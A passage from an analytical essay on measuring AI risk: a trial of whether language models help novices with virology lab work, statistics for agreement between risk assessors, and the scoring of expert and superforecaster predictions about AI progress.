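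If models raise novices' chance of producing a sound plan from 5% to 17%, and novices can carry out 10% of sound plans, their chance of success rises from 0.5% to 1.7%. The difficulty of the hands-on work reduces the gain from 12 percentage points to 1.2, but novices with models are still 3.4 times as likely to succeed.

The relative benefit shrinks if people without models can also arrive at a sound plan. In the Active Site trial, they had eight weeks, unlimited attempts and plenty of instructional videos. Suppose this was enough for 60% of them to arrive at a sound plan, compared with 70% of people with models. If one in ten of these plans then succeeded, the success rates would be 6% and 7%, and a trial with 153 people would almost certainly not detect the difference.

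One of Zhang and colleagues' own benchmarks fits this explanation. On a long virology task, they gave every participant the paper the task was based on. Novices scored 58% without models and 53% with them, a difference too small to matter. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the paper removed much of the need to search for information, which models do well. They also accidentally left out part of the task's instructions, so the example is suggestive at best.

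The test and the trial also measure different outcomes. A novice can copy a model's answer into a test and receive full credit without understanding it. To complete the core laboratory tasks, a participant had to succeed at three things, so one failure meant overall failure even if the model had helped with the rest. Scoring individual answers will therefore tend to show an effect sooner than scoring only complete successes.

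The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has reported more worrying results than Active Site. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the institute found that novices were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus with AI models as with only the internet. Writing a plan is closer to the tasks in Zhang and colleagues' study than to finishing the work in a laboratory. The institute also found that novices with a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. That matters for safety, but researchers can't measure uplift from it unless they know how many novices would have succeeded without a model. In the Active Site trial, for example, more than half of the internet group learned to grow human cells.

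### Bad advice and better models

The Active Site result applies to models that are now well over a year old. Companies released four new frontier models during the trial, and participants got access to some of them only in the last weeks. Active Site intends to repeat the experiment. Until it does, the records of the first trial give some indication of what newer models might change.

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, of the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the research institute RAND, published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a new analysis of participants' conversations with the models. It concentrates on the choice of materials and method, a part of the DNA task that people could do entirely on a computer before starting the practical work. Of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having requested the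 right ones. But many had requested several items, only some of which were right. Their notebooks showed that only 29 used both suitable materials and a suitable method in their final attempt.

Twelve people in the model group completed the task. That is 21% of the 56 who seemed to have chosen correctly, but 41% of the 29 who actually had. The practical work may therefore have been less of an obstacle, and poor advice a greater one, than it seemed from the original figures. The 41% probably overestimates the success rate for novices in general, since people who spotted the right approach may also have been better at the practical work. These counts cover only the model group, so they don't show whether people using websites chose better or worse.

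Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and respond better to badly written questions. They conclude that future trials could find more uplift. This prediction is reasonable, but it assumes that better answers lead to better results, which the 2025 trial cast doubt on. The comparison does have an advantage over an ordinary benchmark, because it used questions that real novices asked while they worked. A new trial could test the prediction directly by giving one group the 2025 models, another the 2026 models and a third only the internet.

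Better use of the models might also help. Hong and colleagues report that 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although beginners can find it easier to photograph a failed experiment than to describe it. However, people who used models more, or who uploaded more images, were not significantly more successful at growing cells. The estimates are imprecise, and heavy use may sometimes have meant that a participant was struggling. METR's essay adds that outside developers may need months to build tools that get the most out of a new model, so a trial held soon after its release could underestimate what people will eventually do with it.

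### Should researchers test novices or experts?

Some critics accept the trial's result but think it addresses the wrong question, because they believe catastrophic harm is more likely to come from people who already have relevant training and need help with a few specific problems. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with science degrees, and US investigators concluded that an army biodefence researcher had carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks. Trained people know what to ask a model and can recognise bad advice. If models become dangerous when used by trained people first, a company that waits for novices to succeed will recognise the danger too late.

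The usual reply is that there are far more novices. Suppose one person in a million would attempt such an attack. A country with 300 million untrained people and 200,000 biologists would then have 300 potential attackers among the untrained and 0.2 among the biologists. The added danger from AI also depends on how much it changes each person's chance of success:

additional successes = number of attackers × increase in each attacker's chance of success.

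With these figures, the increase for biologists would have to be 1,500 times as large as the increase for novices to create the same danger. If models raised a novice's chance by 0.01 percentage points, a rise of 15 points for biologists would be equally dangerous. A rise that large is conceivable, so the ratio isn't a decisive argument for testing novices. It also relies on a guess that both groups contain the same share of would-be attackers.

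The calculation shows a limit of novice trials that applies whichever group is more dangerous. When there are many potential attackers, even a tiny increase in each one's chance of success could matter, and no trial of a practical size could detect an increase of 0.01 percentage points. The Active Site trial can refute the claim that mid-2025 models turned many novices into competent laboratory workers, but it cannot rule out that they increased the risk of a catastrophe.

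The result can't be extended to experts either. Hong and colleagues suggest that trained researchers may gain more from models because they can judge the answers. Prior biology experience did not significantly change how having a model affected participants' attempts to grow cells (p = 0.27), but nobody in the trial had much experience, so this comparison is weak evidence about professionals.

The trial was a suitable test of the claim it addressed, since the public warning in 2025 was specifically that models could give untrained people the skills of experts. But the critics are right that a safety decision should not depend on novices alone. METR's essay calls for work on expert trials to begin now, though it acknowledges that they will be harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit, and success at original research is harder to define than success at an established procedure. Experts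 also differ greatly in skill, so a crossover trial would need fewer of them, if researchers could keep carry-over small.

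## Measuring whether assessors agree

Many risk assessments depend on judgements that no laboratory trial can check, such as how severe a data leak would be or whether a hiring tool belongs in a legal category. Researchers can still test whether other assessors would make the same judgements. Agreement would not prove a judgement right, but if two assessors give the same system different risk levels, a company's decision depends on which of them it asked.

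### How to run an agreement study

Researchers first choose cases like the ones assessors see at work, including some borderline ones. Each assessor gets the same documents and instructions and rates every case alone. Nobody discusses a case until all the ratings are in, because one confident colleague can make a group agree without giving it any new information. If a company has teams assess its systems, researchers should compare the joint ratings of several teams.

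This procedure measures agreement between people. To measure one person's consistency over time, researchers ask the same assessors to rate some of the cases again months later, mixed with new ones to make the old ones harder to recognise. Poor consistency also limits agreement, because an assessor who often contradicts their own earlier ratings can't reliably match anyone else's.

### Cohen's kappa

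The simplest measure is the share of cases on which two assessors give the same answer. It can mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two assessors classify 100 systems:

| | Second assessor: high risk | Second assessor: low risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessor: high risk | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| First assessor: low risk | 7 | 80 | 87 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

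They agree on 85% of the systems. But if each had handed out the same number of labels at random, they would still have agreed on most of them:

chance agreement = 0.13 × 0.12 + 0.87 × 0.88 = 0.7812, or about 78%.

Cohen's kappa shows how much of the possible improvement on chance the assessors achieved:

kappa = (0.85 − 0.7812) ÷ (1 − 0.7812) = 0.31.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Kappa is low here despite the 85% agreement because the assessors agreed on only 5 of the 20 systems that at least one of them called high risk. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 0.05 to 0.58.

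Kappa depends on the mix of cases. If the assessors had both said high risk for 42 systems and low risk for 43, and had split 8 and 7 on the rest as before, raw agreement would still be 85% but kappa would be 0.70. Some researchers therefore use a prevalence-adjusted kappa, which for two categories is twice the raw agreement minus 1. It gives 0.70 for both sets of systems, which makes them easier to compare but hides the assessors' difficulty agreeing on high-risk systems in the first set. Publishing the full table lets readers calculate either version.

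For ordered ratings, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which counts small disagreements less heavily than large ones. The result depends on the choice of weights. In *Beyond Training* (2026), two raters scored seven mechanisms for governing AI on a four-point scale. They agreed exactly on five and differed by one point on two. Kappa was 0.53 without weights, 0.63 with linear weights and 0.74 with quadratic weights, which the raters had chosen in advance. If they had agreed on a particular one of the two disputed mechanisms, the quadratic kappa would have been 0.87.

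### The intraclass correlation

For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, which an earlier section used to describe how alike the members of a team are. Here it is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the cases:

intraclass correlation = variance between cases ÷ (variance between cases + variance between assessors + remaining variance).

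Suppose one assessor scores five systems 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and another scores them 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. The variance between systems is 2.5, the variance between assessors is 2, and there is no residual variance. The intraclass correlation is 2.5 ÷ 4.5 = 0.56, even though both assessors rank the systems identically. The two-point gap would matter to a company that holds back every system scoring 6 or more, because the first assessor would stop one system and the second would stop three. If the company only wanted to know which system to examine first, it could use a version of the measure that ignores constant gaps between assessors.

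Krippendorff's alpha, a third measure, can handle several assessors, missing ratings and different kinds of scale. By convention, researchers draw firm conclusions only from values above 0.80 and tentative ones from values between 0.67 and 0.80.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 chatbot responses

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, tested whether specialists agree about the safety of AI systems' answers. They wrote prompts from imaginary users with problems ranging from attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) to suicidal thoughts, and collected 360 responses from four language models. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together studying the rubric and discussing practice ratings, then rated every response on eight five-point scales without knowing which model had written it.

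| Scale | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 |
| Correctness | 0.204 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 |
| Relevance | 0.256 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 |
| Active listening | 0.295 |

Under a common guideline, values below 0.40 are poor and values of 0.75 or above are excellent. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised the overall figure from 0.27 to 0.53. By the same formula, reaching 0.75 would require averaging the ratings of nine such psychiatrists.

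The psychiatrists' ratings differed from the group's average by 0.598 points for responses concerning suicide, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for ADHD. According to the paper's abstract, they disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, but disagreement was marginally higher for responses that might reinforce hallucinations (0.602) than for suicide. The gap between suicide and ADHD was statistically significant but small for a five-point scale.

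The correlations on the two harm scales are low partly because the scores were so similar. One psychiatrist averaged more than 4.7 out of 5 on both scales, which left little variation between responses for the others to match. The study still gives a clear reason not to rely on a single expert, although three psychiatrists trained in the United States can't represent the profession. Each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so the study can't separate disagreement between psychiatrists from inconsistency in an individual's ratings.

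### Scoring software vulnerabilities

Computer security has better evidence about consistency over time. Many organisations rate software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The assessor answers eight questions, such as whether an attack works only if a user clicks on something, and a formula turns the answers into a severity score from 0 to 10. Everyone uses the same formula, so any difference in scores comes from the answers.

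*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 196 people who used CVSS at work and had done so for 6.5 years on average. Each rated four flaws. One question, called Scope, is whether a flaw in one component can cause damage beyond that component's security limits. For every flaw on which the researchers examined this question, about 60% of participants gave one answer and 40% the other. With that split, two randomly chosen participants would agree 52% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected if each picked an answer at random.

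Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of their original flaws again, along with two they had not seen. 68% of them changed at least one severity level, and 51 of the 118 repeated ratings (43%) differed from the original. This is a serious inconsistency, because the flaws were the same and the levels are broad (none, low, medium, high and critical).

Experience might help assessors agree. *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues, 2018) compared 35 computer science students without security training, 19 students with three to four years of it, and 19 security professionals. All attended the same introductory seminar and then had 90 minutes to score 30 flaws from short written descriptions. The researchers compared seven of each person's answers per flaw with those of the committee responsible for CVSS, so they measured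 error against an official standard rather than agreement between participants.

The professionals had significantly lower odds of error than the untrained students on all seven questions. The security students had significantly lower odds than the untrained students on only four, although the paper says that people with security knowledge were more accurate on every question. The professionals clearly outperformed the security students only on whether an attack needs a user's help. They were wrong on that question 28% of the time, while each student group was wrong 45% of the time. Participants were not randomly assigned to the groups, so other differences between the groups may have contributed to these results.

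More experienced assessors were not consistently more accurate. Among the professionals who described their background, each additional year of experience was associated with lower odds of error on two of the seven questions. In Wunder and colleagues' survey, years of using CVSS had no significant association with accuracy, but people who consulted the official documentation during assessments scored better. About 30% of participants had never read it. A company could probably gain more by giving assessors the relevant guidance than by requiring long experience, though neither study tested this by random assignment.

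### PROBAST and consensus meetings

Medical researchers use PROBAST to judge studies of prediction models, such as models that calculate a patient's chance of having COVID-19. Assessors answer detailed questions in four domains, then rate the risk that flaws in the study have biased its results. The task resembles an AI audit in which people apply a checklist to technical documents, although the risk being rated is bias in the results, not harm to patients.

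More than 30 experts, working in 27 pairs, produced 2,167 PROBAST assessments covering 760 COVID-19 models. Before the pairs discussed their ratings, prevalence-adjusted kappa for the overall judgement was 0.82 for model development and 0.78 for model validation. Agreement was lower on the individual domains and items.

The overall figures may make assessors look more consistent than they are, because most studies of prediction models receive a "high" rating and the adjusted kappa does not correct for agreement that arises because one answer is common. With two categories, an adjusted kappa of 0.82 corresponds to 91% raw agreement. If each assessor had rated 93% of the models as high, the ordinary kappa would have been only about 0.31. PROBAST also makes the overall rating high if any domain is high, so two assessors can give the same overall rating after finding different flaws.

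The pairs then held consensus meetings, which mainly changed ratings of individual items and never changed an overall rating. An organisation that needs only the overall rating might skip the meetings, but they would be more useful to a developer who has to know which flaw to fix. The researchers suggest that planning how to interpret items beforehand, together with well-structured meetings, may explain why their experts agreed more than those in earlier studies. Planning is the more plausible cause because they measured agreement before the pair discussed each study, but they had no comparison group that skipped the planning.

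### What researchers have measured for AI

The EU AI Act sorts AI systems into categories with different legal duties, so inconsistent classification could leave similar products under different rules. No published study appears to have asked several people to classify the same systems independently under the Act and then measured their agreement beyond chance. Several come close:

- Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, watched or tracked 78 employees of a large company as they classified systems with an online tool. Each person assessed their own system, so there were no second ratings to compare.
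- *Good Intentions, Risky Inventions* (2024) reports 85% agreement between two of its authors and a language model on the risk levels of 138 uses of AI. As the worked example shows, 85% may be good or poor, depending on how common each level is.
- Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, examined 12 online tools and describe inconsistent and irreproducible results. They entered the same six scenarios into eight of the tools themselves, which tests the tools but not whether different users would give the same answers.

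There is better evidence on whether assessors agree that a system complies with the Act once it has been classified as high-risk. In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) had six people with legal training judge 120 invented excerpts from technical documents. Three people rated each excerpt from 1 to 5. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.65, just below the minimum for tentative conclusions, and the three ratings for one credit-scoring system were 1, 5 and 5. Two of the six people had strong biases in opposite directions, and without them alpha would have been 0.79. The main analysis rightly includes them, because a real company wouldn't know in advance that it had hired an unusually strict or lenient lawyer.

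In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four raters sorted 87 of the Act's requirements into three groups with a kappa of 0.69. That shows moderate agreement on how to interpret the law, but the raters did not classify any AI systems.

No study seems to have measured agreement on the severity of recorded AI incidents either. *Farsight* (2024), which describes the tool that shows developers relevant incidents, reports the nearest result, and it found low agreement. Seven raters judged the severity and likelihood of 895 possible harms that users had listed, with three raters scoring each harm on a four-point scale. Average weighted kappa was 0.09 for severity and 0.14 for likelihood. The raters were asked only how strongly they agreed that a harm "is severe" or "is likely to happen", so they may have used very different standards.

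People agree more about what kind of incident occurred. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, two coders classified 150 of the incidents involving children before discussing them. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.73 on the type of harm and 0.67 on the main failure behind it. Kappa was 0.58 on whether to flag a case for a plausible worst-case outcome. Mengesha and colleagues asked people whether incidents matched a precise question. Average kappa was 0.56 for injuries involving autonomous vehicles and 0.68 for chatbots and self-harm. Their raters also recorded severity, but the paper reports agreement only on the matches.

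A study of whether assessors agree on severity would need enough serious cases. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) relies on analysts' judgement to rate incidents with autonomous vehicles, and 96% were rated negligible or minor. Two analysts who each assigned 96% of incidents to those levels at random would agree 92% of the time on whether an incident was worse than minor. The paper calls for validated severity scales, such as those traffic authorities use for injuries.

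There appears to be no study in which several people or teams completed the same impact assessment for the same AI system. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), volunteers scored published evaluations of AI models' social impact, and their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.75 and 0.83 for two sets of reports. But scoring what a report contains is much easier than deciding whom a system could harm. A company could run the missing study cheaply by giving six teams the same product description and comparing their completed forms.

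### Why assessors disagree, and which remedies researchers have tested

Some disagreement comes from vague instructions. Schnitzer and colleagues saw users struggle with the AI Act's term "safety component", and some misclassified systems because they considered possible misuse when the question was about intended use. Users opened the tool's definitions and examples more than any other help and rated the help highly, but the researchers did not test whether the help made classifications more consistent.

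Another remedy is to pilot the instructions, discuss the disagreements and revise the instructions. For *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers did this before sorting failures of AI services by cause. When they relabelled 31 incidents using the final instructions, kappa was 0.89. This is promising, but no group labelled the same incidents using the original instructions, and choosing among four technical causes may have been easy anyway.

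Assessors also disagree when they lack facts and fill the gaps differently. A psychiatrist in Jafari and colleagues' study explained that each rater had to imagine the person receiving a response, and might imagine someone different. Even with better instructions, the raters would not know whether that person was a teenager or had family nearby. In Allodi and colleagues' experiment, all three groups rated flaws as more severe than the official committee did when they had too little information. Assessors who lack the same facts may therefore agree because they make the same error.

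*Judgment Sieve* (Chen, 2023) tested separate remedies for ambiguity and disagreement in people's ratings of the similarity of word pairs or the toxicity of online comments. The researchers added context to ambiguous cases and had raters deliberate over cases they disagreed on. Among the most uncertain tenth of cases, ambiguity fell by 21% for word pairs and 26% for comments, and disagreement fell by 22% for word pairs and 11% for comments. In a simulation, applying one remedy to every case reduced one kind of uncertainty on average but increased the other. Cases chosen for extreme uncertainty tend to look less extreme when people rate them again, so a trial of risk assessors should include a group that repeats its ratings without either remedy.

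Disagreements that come from differing values are the hardest to remove. Jafari and colleagues interviewed the psychiatrists and concluded that they had different clinical philosophies. The first looked first for direct harm, the second asked whether a response would encourage someone to seek help, and the third stressed cultural context. The third gave 92% of responses a 2 for boundaries, because few explicitly reminded the user that the response came from an AI. The first thought it was enough for a response to suggest professional help without claiming to provide therapy.

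This is a real difference in values, but the rubric made its effect larger. If the rubric had specified whether an explicit reminder was necessary, the psychiatrists could have agreed on which responses contained one while still disagreeing about whether the responses should. The evidence for the third psychiatrist's consistent philosophy is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper describes 5 as the best score on every scale, but later treats this psychiatrist's high scores on the harm scales as a sign of greater concern. If 5 was also the best score on those scales, this psychiatrist saw less harm than the others.

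Deliberation may bring people with different values closer together, but Jafari and colleagues warn that long discussion can produce conformity. They propose, but did not test, having experts state their approach before they start and having researchers report ratings separately for each approach. Separate ratings would show managers that they have a policy choice to make, which an average would hide, though they would not increase agreement.

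Researchers could use a factorial trial to estimate how much each cause contributes to disagreement. They would randomly assign assessors to the original or clarified instructions, and to a short or full description of each system, then compare agreement in the four groups. If assessors with clarified instructions and full descriptions still disagreed with each other, but each gave similar ratings when they repeated the task later, differing values would be a more likely explanation than confusion or carelessness.

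## Scoring expert forecasts against events

Assessors who agree on a probability may all be wrong. When a forecast has a deadline, researchers can wait until it passes and score the probability against what happened. They have done this for many forecasts about AI, but mostly for technical milestones such as benchmark scores rather than harms.

### Two ways to score a probability

In 2022, forecasters in a large tournament estimated when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given this outcome a probability of 2.3%, and domain experts 8.6%.

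The two most common scores are:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not

log loss = −ln(probability given to what actually happened).

Lower is better for both.

| | Superforecasters (2.3%) | Domain experts (8.6%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.977² = 0.95 | 0.914² = 0.84 |
| Log loss | −ln 0.023 = 3.8 | −ln 0.086 = 2.5 |
| Brier score if there had been no gold | 0.0005 | 0.007 |
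| Log loss if there had been no gold | 0.02 | 0.09 |

A forecast of 50% would have received a Brier score of 0.25 and a logarithmic score of 0.69 whatever happened. Both groups scored much worse than that on this question, but would have scored much better if AI had failed.

The Brier score and log loss treat extreme mistakes differently. Suppose a disaster happens after one assessor gave it a chance of one in a hundred and another gave it one in a million. Their Brier scores are almost the same, 0.98 and 1.00, because the Brier score cannot exceed 1. Their log losses are 4.6 and 13.8, and an assessor who had said 0% would have an infinite loss. Log loss is therefore better at identifying assessors who wrongly dismiss a danger, but a single wrong forecast of 0% can outweigh the rest of an assessor's record.

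Under either score, forecasters do best on average by reporting what they really believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is *q* but reports *p*, the Brier score they should expect is:

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The last term is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so shading the answer in either direction makes the expected score worse.

One result can't show that 2.3% was the wrong probability, since events with that probability sometimes happen. Researchers need many questions to judge calibration. For example, they can check whether about a tenth of the events rated at 10% took place. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms. Collective forecasts generally matched the observed rates but were systematically biased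 in some highly consequential areas.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Olympiad question came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. They answered 172 questions and tried to persuade one another. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the forecasts on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

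Both groups underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they gave to the results that AI systems went on to achieve:

| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

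The experts look better here, but all four rows concern advances that happened. Someone who gave a 90% probability to every proposed breakthrough would have beaten both groups. The experts were also more optimistic about climate technology, where progress was slower than either group predicted. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Perhaps the experts simply expected faster progress in their own fields, which made them more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

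Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. This doesn't prove that experts and superforecasters are equally accurate, because 38 questions are a small sample and some were closely related. For example, one advance in language models could raise several benchmark scores at once. The evidence that superforecasters predicted the laboratory trial of novices better than virologists did is also suggestive at best.

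The institute also compared the participants with other people and with simple rules:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Educated members of the public | 1.82 standard deviations less accurate than the median participant |
| Assuming no change | Individual participants did not beat it |
| Extending the current trend | Individual participants did not beat it |
| Median of participants' forecasts | About 1 standard deviation more accurate than individuals |

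The gap between participants and the public is large, equal to the distance between the 50th and 3rd percentiles. Participants had spent months debating the questions and could win money, so their effort may explain part of the gap.

The simple rules are a harder test. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that they did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Such questions make the no-change rule look safer than it is. If 20 unrelated disasters each have a true probability of 1%, there is an 82% chance that none occurs (0.99²⁰). In that case, someone who gave them all 0% gets a perfect score and beats a forecaster who correctly said 1%. To compare risk assessors with such a rule, researchers need a great many questions or events common enough to occur during the study. But where past rates exist, an assessor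 who can't improve on them adds little.

Taking the median helped because individual errors partly cancelled out. There was weak evidence that the median forecasts beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat trend extrapolation. An organisation that pays for a panel should therefore also extrapolate the trend, which costs almost nothing.

The organisers had hoped to use accuracy on short-run questions to judge whose long-run estimates to trust, but the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was significant. A modest relationship could still exist. Suppose the true correlation between forecasting skill and risk estimates is 0.30, but only a quarter of the variation in short-run scores reflects lasting skill and the rest is luck. The expected correlation in the data falls to 0.15 (0.30 × √0.25), which would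 not be statistically significant about half the time in a study of 169 people. More of the questions resolve in 2030.

### When expertise deserves extra weight

The near tie between experts and superforecasters is consistent with Rae and Alexander's analysis of when engineers should trust expert judgements of safety risk. An expert could forecast better than other people by having information they lack, by understanding what causes the outcome, or by being good at forecasting in general. All three advantages are weakest when there are few relevant past events and nobody understands the causes well, as is often the case with major accidents.

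Experts may have only a small advantage over lay people, even on familiar subjects. In one study that Rae and Alexander discuss, insurance underwriters were only slightly more accurate than lay people at estimating death rates of the kind they saw regularly at work. The advantage tends to disappear when nobody knows the answer until after the forecast. Experts still give narrower ranges than lay people, so they are more confident without being more accurate.

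Experience improves judgement only if people find out how they did. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether a forecast was right, but an engineer who estimates that a safety system will fail once in thousands of years may never find out. Rae and Alexander conclude that experts' opinions plausibly deserve extra weight only on local mechanisms that they understand well. By that standard, a security engineer's opinion should count for more on whether an AI agent has the permissions to delete a customer database, but not on how many companies will lose data to AI agents next year.

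Rae and Alexander also criticise the studies that seemed to show that experts judge risk better than lay people. Influential early research by the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues reported that experts judge risks by likelihood and consequences, while qualitative factors distort lay people's judgements. But the "experts" included a geographer, a lawyer and a biochemist, and they differed from the lay groups in more than expertise. Culture, age, gender and education all influence how people see risk, so any of these could have produced the difference in judgements. The researchers also had not fixed the correct answers in advance. A later review of eight other studies found similar problems, and none of the eight had measured whether anybody's estimates were accurate.

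Accuracy is hard to measure fairly when researchers decide which answers are correct. The researchers are usually risk experts, so other experts may score well because they share the same assumptions. The tournament avoided this problem because events determined the answers, although the organisers still chose the questions.

Whether a study needs demographically matched groups depends on its purpose. A company deciding whom to consult only needs to know who is more accurate, regardless of whether the advantage comes from training, wealth or age. A researcher who claims that expertise caused the advantage needs to rule out other explanations. But if people became experts through education, matching the groups on education removes part of the effect under study.

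Superforecasters deserve some of the same scepticism. They earned their reputation mostly by forecasting newsworthy events, especially in politics, and Rae and Alexander point out that they may have succeeded through general knowledge of current affairs rather than a skill that works on any subject. Superforecasters' forecasts were further from the outcome than the experts' on all four of the tournament's AI questions, which is consistent with this explanation.

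### The record up to late 2026

Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

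| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
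| AI solves an open mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median AI researcher) | September 2026 |

The last forecast came from a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024. Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by December 2027. OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one in September 2026, which gives the 7% forecast a Brier score of 0.86 and a log loss of 2.7. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a forecast closer to the outcome, with the median expert giving a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040.

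A review like this can exaggerate the bias if it includes forecasts whose deadlines have not passed. In October 2026, Todd could already see that a forecast for December was too low, but a forecast that looked too high might still come true. Todd's own prediction of $225 billion in revenue for leading AI companies by the end of the year could turn out to be too high. This problem can't explain errors as large as the one on FrontierMath, but it makes a count of misses in each direction misleading. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

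Not everyone underestimated progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey that AI Digest ran around the start of 2025. Most of the 421 participants had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. The median forecasts for the end of 2025 were almost exactly right on FrontierMath (40%, compared with an actual 40.7%) and on a test of machine learning research (1.1, compared with 1.13). They were too high on one programming benchmark, at 88% compared with 80.9%, and too low on a cybersecurity benchmark, at 62% compared with 82%. Participants expected three leading companies to have a combined revenue rate of $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion.

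Some experts forecast faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, described a rapid advance to superintelligence. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised the estimate to about 75%.

The AI Digest survey also contains a rare attempt to forecast risk assessments. Participants estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise the official risk level of its models during 2025. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three levels. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill. The forecasts were also scored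 against a company's decisions about its models rather than a measured danger. The laboratory trial held that same year found no significant benefit from models for novices attempting the core tasks.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which lets researchers track how the same people's views change. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a wave from April and May 2026. Participants rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Since the summer of 2025, the average expected level had risen from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, but had barely changed among the public.

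Experts and superforecasters may still have been too cautious. The survey asked for the longest software task, measured by the time it takes a human expert, that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The median answers were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a result showing that AI had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Superforecasters were no longer the more conservative group on this measure. They expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, while experts expected it by 2030.

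Human forecasters can now also be compared with AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs. The professionals had won by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. In the summer of 2026 their lead was 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but that researchers still need to learn how well it does on less conventional ones. An expensive expert panel should now have to show that it improves on a cheap AI forecast, at least on ordinary questions.

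### Are extinction estimates too unreliable to use?

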